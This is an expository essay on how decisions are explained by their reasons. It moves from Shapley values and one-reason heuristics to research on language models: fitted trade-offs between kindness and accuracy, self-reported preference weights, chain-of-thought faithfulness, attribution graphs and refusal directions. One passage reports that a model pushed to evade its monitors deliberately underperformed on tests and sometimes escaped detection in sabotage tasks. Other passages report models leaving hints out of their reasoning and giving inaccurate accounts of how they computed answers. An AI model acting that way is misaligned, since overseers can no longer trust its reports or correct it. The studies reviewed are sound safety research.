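Amelie goes on both days if she can see both Carol and Steve. On the cheap day, removing only one friend changes nothing. Someone who tested each in turn might conclude that neither mattered, but Amelie would stay home if both were removed. Researchers who silence one part of a neural network at a time can make the same mistake when another part compensates. On the expensive day, removing either friend stops the trip, so someone who tested only one would conclude that this friend was the reason.

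### Dividing the credit

We could try to avoid this problem by giving each reason a share of the credit. The best-known method is from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. We start with no reasons for the trip and add them one at a time, in every possible order, recording how much each changes the outcome. A reason's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all the orders.

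With two reasons there are only two orders. Let a trip count as 1 and staying at home as 0.

| Order of adding | Carol, cheap day | Steve, cheap day | Carol, expensive day | Steve, expensive day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol, then Steve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steve, then Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

On the cheap day, whichever friend we add first is enough to send Amelie to Chicago, and the second adds nothing. On the expensive day, the first friend makes no difference, and she goes only once we add the second. The averages are the same on both days. But if Steve tells her he will be away, she will still go on the cheap day and stay home on the expensive one, and nobody could tell this from the shares.

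We can distinguish the two days with one extra number, the effect of both reasons together minus the effects that each has alone. It is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 on the cheap day and 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 on the expensive day. A negative number means that either reason can substitute for the other, and a positive number means that both are needed.

The shares also don't measure how much each reason weighs, because they can change with the fare while Amelie's feelings about her friends stay the same. Suppose Carol counts for 5 and Steve for 2. If the fare counts for 1, either friend would be enough, and each gets ½. If it counts for 4, only Carol would be enough, so she gets 1 and Steve gets 0. If it counts for 6, Amelie needs both, and each gets ½ again.

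A complete list of what she would do with every combination of reasons contains more information than the shares do, but each further reason doubles its length, so ten reasons give 1,024 combinations. Even the complete list may not show which reasons she acted on, because two people can respond identically to every change in their reasons and still have acted on different ones. The avocado shopper would have gone for the avocados, the yoghurt or both, but not if he had neither reason. Amelie's cheap day follows the same pattern, yet she took both friends into account, while he never thought about the yoghurt.

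### Deciding on the first difference

Some choices really do depend on one reason, because the person, or the rule, stops looking after finding it. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule of this kind called "take the best". It is meant for questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Suppose someone doesn't know the answer but knows some relevant facts, which psychologists call cues, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. The rule works as follows:

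1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. Otherwise, compare the cities on the most reliable cue.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, or you don't know whether it does, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, go on to the next most reliable. If you run out of cues, guess.

The take-the-best rule never adds cues together, so no number of weaker cues can outweigh the one that decides. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used computer simulations to compare it with methods that use all the information, including multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. The rule matched or beat all of them in both speed and accuracy.

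Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, describe further tests. In one, the task was to predict which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness, using data on 50 cities and six cues. They measured a cue's reliability by taking the pairs of cities that it separates and calculating the proportion in which it points to the right city. Rent control came first, at 0.90. These are the data for three of the cities, with the cues in order:

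| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vacancy rate below the median | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature above the median | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unemployment above the median | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poverty above the median | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public housing below the median | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 |

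For Los Angeles and Chicago, the rule stops at rent control and correctly gives Los Angeles. For Los Angeles and New York, it has to go as far as public housing, and is right again. For Chicago and New York, it stops at rent control and wrongly gives New York.

The researchers randomly chose half of the cities, used them to order the cues and fit the regression, and then tested both methods on the other half. They also tried a rule called Minimalist, which looks up cues in random order. The regression fit the first half most closely, but take the best was more accurate on the second. The two simple rules averaged 2.1 and 2.4 cues per decision, while the regression used all six.

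The result also held on average across 20 prediction problems, on subjects from house prices and professors' salaries to rainfall. The data sets contained between 11 and 395 items and between 3 and 19 cues. Both simple rules looked up fewer than a third of the cues. Take the best again predicted new cases better than regression did, and Minimalist was not far behind. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a method that estimates many weights from a small sample also picks up accidents of that sample, whereas the best cues tend to remain good ones. On average, Take the best came within three percentage points of a much more elaborate statistical model but did not beat it. When there are very many cues, simply counting them can work better.

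If someone asks why the rule selected Los Angeles over Chicago, "because Los Angeles has rent control" is a complete answer, since the rule used no other factor to decide between them. "Because of Carol" was not a complete answer on Amelie's expensive day. The rent control answer is also contrastive, because the two cities differ on rent control. Public housing is equally the deciding reason between Los Angeles and New York, although a listener may also need to know that the cities tied on everything ranked above it.

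Yet both methods tried on Amelie misdescribe the Chicago case. If we delete rent control from the data, the cities tie on vacancies, temperature separates them, and the rule still chooses Los Angeles. Rent control therefore made no difference, judged by removal. Shapley values give rent control and temperature equal credit, though the rule never looked at the temperature. With no cues, the rule would guess, and so choose Los Angeles half the time. Adding either cue makes the choice certain, and adding the other then changes nothing, so each is credited with half of the increase in probability, or a quarter.

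### Do people decide this way?

A rule's accuracy in a simulation does not show that anyone uses it. Gigerenzer and colleagues report an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. They had six cues, including profitability and staff qualifications. They judged the first 24 pairs without feedback and then began to receive it. Take the best determined the correct answer in about 90% of cases for one group, and a rule that weighted and added the cues did so in about 90% of cases for the other. Choices that agreed with take the best became more frequent over time in the first group and less frequent in the second.

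So people's choices can move towards a one-reason rule or away from it, depending on which gets better results. The experiment does not show how often people decide on one reason in ordinary life, where feedback is less clear. It also counts every choice that matches the rule, though a person can make the same choice by weighing several reasons.

Gigerenzer and colleagues state a theorem that adding up the weights gives the same choices as take the best whenever each cue has a greater weight than all the later cues combined, as with weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The later cues can then never outweigh the first one that separates the options. The researchers found weights of this kind in 4 of their 20 data sets.

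In such a case, a consultant who says she chose a company because its staff were better qualified might have looked at nothing else, or she might have considered all six cues and found that this one outweighed the rest. Either way, she would make the same choice between every pair of companies. To tell which she did, we would have to know what she looked up before she decided.

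## A language model giving feedback that should be kind and accurate: stated reasons and measured weights

The consultant's choices could not show whether she had weighed six cues or stopped at the first, and a language model's choices raise a similar problem. Suppose a user has baked a poor cake and asks a model what it thinks. The kindest answer is not the most accurate one. Researchers can estimate from many such answers how much weight the model gave to kindness and to accuracy, then compare the estimate with the reasons the model gives.

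### A formula for polite speech

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used short scenes from an experiment that Erica Yoon and colleagues ran with people. In one, someone bakes a cake and asks a person who knows about baking how it tasted. The prompt gives that person's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model picks what they would say from eight options: four descriptive words, such as "good" and "amazing", and their negations.

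To interpret the choices, the researchers used Yoon's formula for polite speech. It gives each phrase three scores, called utilities:

- *Informational utility* is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears the phrase will infer the right number of stars.
- *Social utility* is the number of stars the listener will infer on average, since people like to hear that their cake was good.
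- *Presentational utility* measures how well the phrase makes the speaker come across as someone with a particular balance between informing and pleasing. This balance, φ, runs from 0 (only pleasing) to 1 (only informing).

These scores depend on how a listener interprets each phrase. The formula starts with a listener who takes phrases literally and a simple speaker who balances informing and pleasing that listener. A second listener infers from a phrase what such a speaker probably thought and wanted. The speaker in the scene chooses a phrase with this second listener in mind. To measure how each language model interprets the phrases literally, the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who gave the cake two stars thought it was "good".

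The formula then adds up the utilities, each multiplied by a weight:

total utility = ω(inf) × informational + ω(soc) × social + ω(pre) × presentational

The weights are shares that sum to 1. The probability of choosing a phrase is proportional to exp(α × total utility), where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the phrase with the highest total. If α is 0, every phrase is equally likely.

In this invented example of how the weights work, a cake deserves one star and presentational utility has no weight. The last three columns give the total utility for three pairs of weights, and each pair lists the informational weight first.

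| Phrase | Chance that the listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| "not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.2 | −0.18 | **0.84** | 1.52 |
| "good" | 0.01 | 4.0 | −2.02 | 0.56 | **2.28** |

A speaker who cares mainly about accuracy tends to say "terrible", and one who cares mainly about kindness tends to say "good". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" is the most likely choice. The speaker would choose it 39% of the time if α were 1 and 62% if α were 5.

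Ruth could only save the child or go to lunch, so she could act on only one of her reasons. "Not amazing" is a compromise between accuracy and kindness. Neither reason alone would lead a speaker to it, because "terrible" is more accurate and "good" is kinder. Kindness explains why the speaker didn't say "terrible", and accuracy explains why he didn't say "good", so naming only one reason leaves part of the choice unexplained. People in Yoon's experiment made the same compromise, using more indirect phrases such as "not amazing" when they were trying to be both informative and kind about bad work.

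### How the weights shifted

To fit the formula, researchers record a language model's choices and estimate the values of the weights, φ, and α that make those choices most probable. Murthy and colleagues did this for models from Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI that were available in early 2025, some of which reasoned before answering. They also varied the goal in the prompt.

Without a stated goal, the models that reasoned first had a φ about 0.2 higher, so their choices projected more concern with informing. A medium amount of reasoning had about the same effect as a small amount. Some of the shift could come from other differences between the models, since the OpenAI comparison was between ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini, and the Google comparison was between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The informational weight was higher with a small amount of reasoning for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not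 significantly so for Google.

When the prompt asked the models to put accurate feedback ahead of making someone feel good, the informational weight was high and φ rose sharply. When it asked for the reverse, both fell, and the main increase was in the presentational weight rather than the social weight. In the formula's terms, the models chose more like a speaker who wants to seem kind than one who wants the listener to feel good. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. People given the same goals shifted in a similar direction on some measures, but much less.

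The researchers also tracked the weights of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, during preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. They trained each model on two sets of examples, using two methods for each set. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Examples chosen for truthfulness and following instructions raised the informational weight more than examples that emphasised harmlessness. But the starting model appeared to matter more than either the examples or the method. Qwen's informational weight stayed higher than Llama's throughout.

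### What a fitted weight leaves open

The fitted weights resemble those in Broome's weighing explanations, but they describe what the choices were sensitive to, not how much kindness or accuracy ought to count. They also don't show that the language model calculated any utilities. A model might just have learned from its training text that people often call a one-star cake "not amazing". If it made the same choices, it would get the same weights, even if nothing inside it represented the listener's feelings.

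The fit can also divide credit only among the goals in the formula. If a model tended to avoid extreme words, for example, this habit might be counted as concern for the listener. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the three goals, which come from studies of people, may not be the best ones for describing language models. They tested the weights on choices they had not used for fitting, and the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values. The weights therefore help to predict new choices, but a formula with different goals might predict them as well or better.

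### Asking a model for its weights

A model's own explanation could fill this gap if it were accurate, but it could go wrong in two ways. Suppose a model calls the cake "not amazing" and is asked why. If it mentions only accuracy, it omits kindness, which also mattered. If it mentions both but claims that accuracy counted for more, when its choices show that kindness did, it misstates their weights.

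Researchers can detect a misstated weight only if they know the right one, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instilled known weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom always chose between options of one kind. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The options differed on five attributes, such as suction power and noise for the vacuum systems. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used them to work out which options the character would choose. The models saw 50 of these choices per character but never saw the weights.

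The researchers used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they presented further choices and asked the model to report how heavily it weighted each attribute. The model could not infer the weights from its earlier answers, which it could not see, or from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

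| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the training examples and weights in the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in its choices and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights in its choices and weights reported by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The last row shows that the models were not just guessing from what people usually prefer. To train the models to report their weights, the researchers gave them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. For GPT-4o, the correlation for these existing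 preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

This experiment measures misstated weights but cannot measure omissions, because the prompt asked for a number for every attribute and the researchers discarded replies that left one out. A correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

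### Where the reports come from

A report can be accurate even if it doesn't come from observing a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training might have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they then retrieved. Similarly, a person can know that she cares a lot about price without noticing what influenced her choice in the shop today. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility themselves and take no position on whether the models introspected.

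Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with models from the Qwen3 family, whose inner workings they could examine. Accurate choices came well before accurate reports. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights in its choices at only about 0.25. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the family learned to choose well but not to report accurately.

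The researchers suspected that the accuracy of the model's reports depended on where in the network its preferences were stored. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In a Qwen3 model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports markedly more accurate than training later layers as well. The preferences may have to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that produce reports to use them.

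To test this, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49. On a measure where 1 means the two tasks used the network in the same way, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08.

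So two models can make very similar choices through different internal processes, as the doubt about fitted weights suggested. The result is also some evidence that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the researchers had built every accurate reporter on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so some of the difference could be due to the longer training. Even if choosing and reporting share a source, the model may be drawing on a stored preference each time without monitoring any particular decision.

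Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can learn to predict what would change its answers. They added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed Qwen3-8B's answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the result, and its predictions were exactly right 83% of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 58% after training on the same task. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 9% and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

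Copies also did better at predicting what would happen when researchers altered the model's internal activity. In a third task, models described what features inside Llama-3.1-8B stood for. A closely related model, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while a much larger but less similar one did worse. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways other models can't. Llama-3-8B's performance suggests that close similarity may be enough to gain the advantage.

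The hint task is about omission, because an untrained model usually failed to detect that the hint had made a difference. It doesn't measure how much weight the hint had. A hint could also contribute to an answer the model would have given anyway, as Steve did to Amelie's decision on the cheap day.

### Naming the most important reason

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), each model had to choose between two options and name the one attribute that mattered most. The options might be two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers fitted weights to 4,800 of each model's choices on a theme, then used those weights to work out the main reason for each new choice.

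The main reason for a choice depends on both the weight of each attribute and how much the options differ on it, so it is not always the attribute with the greatest weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of 0.8. If the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1 and safety contributes 1.6. Safety is then the main reason for this choice, even though efficacy has the greater weight.

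Across four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the fitted weights predicted about 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one calculated from the weights only 61% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extended reasoning. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it, so they were not naming attributes at random.

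The 61% probably makes the models look worse than they were. The researchers calculated the main reason for the option that the weights predicted, even when the model chose the other one. In those cases, a model that gave a reason for its actual choice would nearly always count as wrong. If all those cases counted as wrong, the match in the remaining cases was about 76%. Freedman and Toni also describe the fitted weights as a reconstruction, not the truth about what drove each choice.

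The instructions allowed the models to give only one reason, so omitting the others was not a fault. The experiment tests whether they gave the reason that weighed most. A wrong answer matters less when two attributes contributed almost equally. In that case, even the right answer would leave out nearly half of what favoured the choice.

### Reasons that models write unprompted

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for their weights, but a model writes its chain of thought without being asked to list what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1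 in 39%. Chains of thought that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so length was not evidence that an explanation was complete.

Young used the same six kinds of hint with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged a hint least often, in 35.5% of cases, when it appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, compared with 53.9% when it was another person's opinion. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so it would be risky to conclude that the newer models are more open about hints than the two that Chen and colleagues tested.

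The published answer is often less informative than the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" when the hint was a professor's opinion. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the results were:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
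| In both | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

Models were most open about the professor, mentioning him in both texts in 58.8% of cases. They were much less open about information that seemed leaked or stolen.

The hint may not have influenced the model in some of these cases, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. A keyword also shows only that the model mentioned something. A model could write that a professor favours C, claim to ignore this, and then choose C because of it. The search would count this as an acknowledgement, although the model had wrongly reported giving the professor's opinion no weight.

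All of these hint studies measure omission. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) proposes a measure that also accounts for how much each consideration matters. It compares a concept's effect on a model's answers with how likely the model's explanations are to cite that concept as an influence. Explanations are faithful under this definition if they often cite concepts with large effects and rarely cite those with negligible effects. The measure would detect a model that regularly mentions accuracy but seldom mentions kindness when kindness has the greater effect, but it would miss a model that always mentions both and always exaggerates the influence of accuracy.

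Newer models may omit more from their chain of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought was less able to detect what it was doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks.

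The overview gives no rates for these results and does not discuss the weights of reasons. OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Still, such an omission would mislead anyone trying to infer a model's motives from its reasoning after an incident. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

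## A language model deciding whether to answer: what its internal mechanisms show

Researchers can audit a language model without relying on its chain of thought by tracing the internal steps that lead to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model answered "Basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of such a sports figure.

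The model apologised partly because it did not recognise the name. The researchers also found a tendency to decline that does not depend on the name.

### How to build and read an attribution graph

The researchers' main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to one word of its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Because a single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things, the researchers train a second system to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to interpret. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average at each word or word fragment. To label a feature, the researchers look at passages that activate it.

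They then build a graph for one prompt:

1. Record which features are active as the model processes the prompt.
2. Add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activity. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Remove whatever contributes little. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
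5. Group related features by hand and trace the main paths back from the answer.

In the third step, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, which can be positive or negative. The later feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold.

The graph describes the imitation of the model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they raise or lower the activity of a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

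### Declining by default

A language model first learns to continue text. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting them as a user's question, it continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess, since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. Later training teaches the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

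The graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport favour naming a sport, but a group that the researchers call "can't answer" features favours an apology and has the stronger effect. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect and also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

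When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features for Jordan activate other features that stand for a known person or a known answer, and these inhibit the "can't answer" features. The invented numbers below show how this could work. Each entry is the activity of a group of features multiplied by the strength of its connection to the "can't answer" features.

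| Input to the "can't answer" features | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| From features for any conversation with a user | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| From features for an unfamiliar name | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| From features for a known answer | 0 × (−2) = 0 | 2 × (−2) = −4 |
| Total | 5 | −1 |

If the threshold is 0, the "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan. In this example, the model would decline to answer about Batkin even without the features for an unfamiliar name, because the default alone contributes 3.

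The two cases differ in how the losing tendency lost. With Batkin, the features that favoured naming a sport stayed active but the other path outweighed them, much as the child's danger outweighed Ruth's promise to meet Emma for lunch. With Jordan, the known-answer features largely suppressed the tendency to decline before it could be weighed against answering, which is more like Emma releasing Ruth from the promise.

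"Because it recognised the name" is a good explanation of why the model answered the question about Jordan rather than declining, but not of why it answered basketball rather than chess. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the choice of basketball to a path from the Jordan features to basketball, which worked alongside a general path from the word "sport" to the names of sports.

Several interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Ferrando and colleagues had already used a different method to find features for known and unknown names and shown that these affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

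The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was apparently not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and they had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects.

### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model declined to answer.

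The sports questions suggested that Karpathy's name may have been familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model had no reliable answer to give. The researchers found that several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When they inhibited these features strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. Activating the same features in the question about Batson made the model invent an answer.

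The features that suppress the default respond to familiarity, which usually accompanies having an answer but did not in Karpathy's case. Someone who saw only the reply might wrongly say that the model named a paper because it knew his work, though that kind of explanation is right for "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether these features reflect any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a plausible guess based on the name.

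*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the more modest interpretation. In a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, it looks for a direction in internal activity that separates questions the model declined from questions it answered wrongly. The direction it finds late in the network corresponds mainly to the words that begin a refusal, so the paper interprets it as a late commitment to those words, not as a general representation of self-knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently, and a late signal like this could still depend on earlier features for familiar names.

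### Adding 36 and 59

Paths in an attribution graph can also each contribute part of an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. The first combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The second includes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these favour an answer that ends in 5, so together the two paths favour 95.

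Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two paths were separate. When they inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate stayed mostly intact, but the model answered 98, as one would expect if both numbers had ended in 9. But when they inhibited the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

Each path explains a different contrast. The last-digit path explains why the answer was 95 rather than 94, and the estimate explains why it was 95 rather than 45. Neither would lead to this answer by itself, just as neither kindness nor accuracy alone would lead to the phrase "not amazing".

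When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They built a graph for this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. The model's reply left out both paths. It included the sum 6 + 9, but only as a step in the method children learn at school, which the model apparently did not use. The researchers think this happens because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

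The models in the hint studies often left out something that had influenced them. Here the model also described a different procedure from the one it used. Its explanation would be good if a person had given it, and the answer was correct, so nothing in the conversation would make a reader suspicious.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they warn that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For almost every prompt they investigated, the model used several paths at once.

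A graph can also omit the kind of competing consideration that worried Davidson, because it normally includes only active features. A graph of the question about Jordan would show routes to "basketball" and little or no sign of the model's tendency to decline. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing that prompt with the one about Batkin. Without a suitable comparison, they would have had to search among tens of millions of inactive features.

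The method also does not explain why the model draws on particular earlier parts of the prompt at each step, a process called attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is what most people would want to know.

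Even the labels depend on the researchers' judgement. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, so the researchers often group several under one name, as they did with "can't answer". A competition between two tendencies may therefore look simpler in their diagram than it is in the network.

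Other groups can now check this work on other models, because Anthropic has released software for making attribution graphs of publicly downloadable models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

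### One direction for refusal, or several

Models also decline requests because the requests are harmful. Andy Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in their internal activity, meaning a pattern spread across many units that can be present more or less strongly. They called this direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, so for a time a single quantity seemed to determine whether a model would refuse, whatever the harmful request was about.

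*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several such directions, and also whole regions of them, called cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. The original direction was therefore one of many that could play the same role. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other as the model's activity passes through later layers, so the researchers used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if changing one leaves the other unaffected. They found several directions that passed this test.

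In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later examined whether models represent different grounds for refusing in different ways. They studied three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, using 11 sets of prompts that called for some kind of refusal or had wrongly received one. The prompts included requests for help with a crime, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that made sense only if the model had a body.

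Joad and colleagues found a direction for each set and compared them using cosine similarity, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. In the model they examined most closely, Gemma-2-9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible ones.

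Yet the directions had much the same effect on whether the model refused. When the researchers strengthened any one of the 11 in Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The form of the refusal varied with the direction. One direction produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, another produced brief statements of confusion, and others produced refusals that mentioned harm or the law. When Joad and colleagues broke the directions down into features, they found a core shared by all the kinds of refusal and many more specialised features found in only some of them.

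The 2024 claim that different refusals have something in common therefore seems to have been right. A single factor may be enough to explain why a model refused rather than complied, but it won't explain why the model treated one request as dangerous and another as unclear. A user whose harmless question was refused will probably want to know why the model treated it that way.

Evidence also suggests that identifying a request as harmful and refusing it are separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, slightly later. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when it did not refuse. This slightly resembles weakness of will, because the model's behaviour does not follow its assessment. However, Davidson's weak-willed agent judges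 that refraining would be better, while the model's representation of harm may only classify the request.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and identified several dozen features that regularly influenced refusals. Features for particular dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. They concluded that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test.

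### Backups and rival explanations

Experiments that remove one part of a network can miss what that part was doing, because other parts may compensate. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features for refusal that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. If a backup takes over completely, removing the earlier features changes nothing, like removing one friend on Amelie's cheap day. Ameisen and colleagues therefore do not require a mechanism to be strictly necessary to count as important.

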